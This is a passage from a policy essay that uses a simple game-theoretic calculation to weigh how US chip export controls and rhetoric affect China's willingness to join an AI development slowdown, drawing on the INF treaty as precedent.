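A rival that is behind has to consider how a joint slowdown would affect its chances of winning as well as its safety. The New Indian Express summarises a model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on the gap between two countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, this danger ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

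A simpler calculation, using invented numbers, shows why chip controls can help or hurt. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to China, coming second 0.5 and a catastrophe 0. Racing carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a joint slowdown halves that risk. If there is no catastrophe, China has a 30 per cent chance of winning without chip controls and a 10 per cent chance with effective ones.

| What China expects | Value of racing | Value of a joint slowdown |
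|---|---|---|
| **No chip controls either way** | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| **Controls either way, and they work** | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| **Controls either way, but China overcomes them if it races** | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| **Controls that end if China slows down** | 0.44 | 0.59 |

China refuses to slow down only in the third case, where it expects to build good enough chips of its own but fears that a slowdown would lock it into second place before it could. Beijing is spending heavily on its own chips, so it may well see its position this way. Even then, China would agree to slow down if it feared the technology more. If it thought that racing carried a 40 per cent risk and a slowdown 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.39 and slowing down 0.44.

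American talk about winning has the opposite effect. If Chinese leaders regard an American victory as Bessent regards a Chinese one, coming second is worth nothing to them. In the third case, racing would then be worth 0.24 and a joint slowdown only 0.09. Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, makes a related point about Amodei's language in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He thinks Amodei may be right to defend export controls, but doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. He would rather begin with what both countries stand to lose.

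Amodei's worry about the opposite mistake is also reasonable. He warned, according to Forbes, that if America limited itself and China did not comply, Beijing could gain geopolitical dominance. Lifting the controls would reduce the American lead, and a bad bargain might bring no Chinese restraint in return, so the first steps would have to be small enough to reverse.

The fourth row of the table gives China the strongest reason to agree and most resembles the zero option. Reagan offered to give up every Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missile if the Soviet Union gave up its SS-20s, and in the end he did. If Western strength brought about the 1987 treaty, it did so partly because Reagan was willing to trade the missiles away. Supporters of chip controls who cite that history should say what they would accept in exchange for giving up the controls.

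So far the controls have grown while the talks continued. The Commerce Department published its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting and with the first official AI dialogue still to come. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule ran counter to the leaders' understandings, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Yet Washington already licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, as VOA notes, so it treats at least part of the controls as adjustable. No American official appears to have offered to adjust them in return for a slower pace.
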